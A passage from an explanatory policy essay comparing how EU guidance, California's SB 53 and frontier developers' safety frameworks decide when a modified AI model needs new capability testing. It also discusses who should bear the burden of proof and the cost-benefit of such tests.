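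The second condition compares capability levels, regardless of what caused them. In the running example, the new release scores 52% and the old one 40%, so the new release fails even if the developer proves that the fine-tuning was not responsible. The third condition is closer to a causal claim because the developer has to predict what each known difference will do. It matters most when the effects of those differences cancel out. If the code reviews had raised the model's skill and extra refusals had brought its score back to 40%, the release would pass on benchmarks and could fail only the third condition.

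A developer can meet the second and third conditions more easily by investigating less. If the developer read the second condition as "not significantly higher", a model scoring 9 points above the reference would still meet it in a test with 200 separate questions per model. The developer should instead have to show that any increase is below an equivalence margin. The third condition depends on which differences the developer knows of, and a developer that has studied its model less will know of fewer.

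Small increases can also accumulate across releases. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes the reference as a model that has already been shown to comply with the Code. If a model that got the lighter treatment can then serve as the reference for the next, five releases that each gain 2 points would add up to 10 points without an outside evaluator seeing any of them. A careful developer would keep comparing every release with the last model that outsiders tested.

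### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (the National Law Review's figure) must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

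The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a new report, so each company writes its own test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework for California and its summary for the EU. It gives examples of changes that would lead OpenAI to update a European report, such as further training that materially changes what a model can do, but has no separate definition for California. An outsider who thinks OpenAI should have filed a report on a modified model therefore has little to cite as a standard.

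Even a company that files a report only has to describe the modified model, not explain what the modification did. A company that chooses to explain is still subject to California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that announced "the fine-tuning added no dangerous ability" based on 200 test questions might have to argue that the statement was reasonable.

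Someone who fine-tunes another company's model with little computation is not a frontier developer under SB 53 and has none of these duties.

### What prompts a new test at the companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
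- any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff will use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large increase in capability

The tests use the best scaffolds available. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound and reassesses when they improve. Its triggers for reassessment don't include an amount of training computation, which makes sense because OpenAI says in the same document that advances in reasoning can bring new capabilities with less training than before.

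If a model did not reach the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for versions that it fine-tunes, distils or compresses, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is fine for a model far below the threshold, but the same presumption applies to a model just below it, for which a gain of a few points could be enough to reach it. The fourth trigger is also somewhat circular, since someone has to test an update to discover that its capability rose unexpectedly. The governance framework partly fixes this by listing the release of an updated model as a possible occasion for lighter tests.

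Google DeepMind and Anthropic at first used numerical triggers for testing their models. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the trigger at a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 assessed its current models together. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies generally call for testing whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability.

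The old numbers were proxies, like the EU's, but they had the advantage of being counted from the last model the company had fully assessed, so small changes accumulated. Five changes that each multiplied effective compute by 1.3 would raise it 3.7-fold in total, just under a fourfold trigger, and a sixth would exceed the trigger.

| Rule | What is at issue | What usually decides it |
|---|---|---|
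| EU guidelines on outside modifiers | Whether the modification significantly changed the model | Computation, as a stand-in |
| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" | The model's level compared with a reference model | Benchmark scores and known differences |
| SB 53, "substantially modified" | Left to the developer | The developer's own criteria |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds for hacking | The model's level after the change | Tests with strong scaffolds |
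| OpenAI's top threshold for self-improvement | Whether AI causes much faster progress | Judgement and the pace of new models |

Only the first and last rows involve a causal claim. The last row, like Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, concerns a model's effect on research rather than a modification's effect on the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology also concerns a model's effects, because it requires the model to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can cross this threshold, or stay below it, without its developer knowing which training step was responsible.

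### Who should have to prove what

The main argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer has the checkpoints, logs and training data, while outsiders often have only published scores. If outsiders had to prove that a modification was dangerous, the developer could prevent this by keeping its records private. The Code also tends to place the burden on developers, since signatories often have to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

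OpenAI has accepted a version of this for levels of capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It began monitoring all of the model's tool use without waiting for proof. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have left weaker precautions in place for more than three weeks. This is only one case, and a company that always assumed the worst would also have false alarms. Later in September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety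 case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation, as a goal.

Precautions like these take a lot of computation and can delay research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, and some research was still on hold while the company moved to more secure systems. A small company that fine-tunes an open model couldn't take comparable precautions, and if everyone who modifies a model had to, most would stop modifying models or ignore the rule.

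How much testing is worth its cost depends on what the modification is likely to do. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and catches half of the dangerous modifications, and one dangerous modification in a hundred would otherwise lead to $1 billion of damage, the sum at which OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk as severe. If p is the chance that a given modification is dangerous, a test prevents damage worth on average

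p × 0.5 × 0.01 × $1 billion = p × $5 million

and pays for itself when p is above 1%. Fine-tuning on radiological images is surely far below that, and fine-tuning on working exploits may be far above it. The figures are invented, but any plausible ones would favour a burden that depends on the content of the training data over one that depends on the amount of computation.

Critics also object, correctly, that nobody can prove an effect is exactly zero, but none of these rules requires such proof. They refer to "significant" changes, "material" changes and "negligible" margins without giving numbers, so a developer can decide what counts as negligible after seeing its results. A regulator could require the developer to set and justify its equivalence margin before it sees the results.

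### Testing only the finished system

A developer could test the complete system before each release and apply the safeguards required for its capability level, without determining what caused a gain. An attacker doesn't care whether a model learned to find flaws from code reviews or from a later checkpoint. OpenAI's thresholds for hacking work roughly this way.

The approach catches abilities that appear only when two changes are combined, which separate tests of each change would miss. It also requires fewer answers. When scores are near 50%, about 620 questions are enough to show, with the same 80% power as before, that a model whose true score is 5 points below a limit is below it. The comparison with and without the fine-tuning needed 1,240 questions for each of two models, or four times as many answers in total.

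A test of the whole system is therefore better than causal analysis for deciding whether to release it with these safeguards, but it leaves other questions unanswered. Deciding which changes are worth a new test still requires judging which ones might have an effect. A gain that stays between two thresholds prompts no new safeguards, however large it is, and the developer may carry its cause over into the next model. If the system turns out to be dangerous, the test doesn't show whether withdrawing the scaffold would help. It also doesn't show whether the code reviews are safe to publish.

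A system also usually keeps changing after its developer releases it. Customers add tools, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that include fine-tuning if the company plans to release a model's weights. These tests in effect check in advance what other people's modifications could cause.
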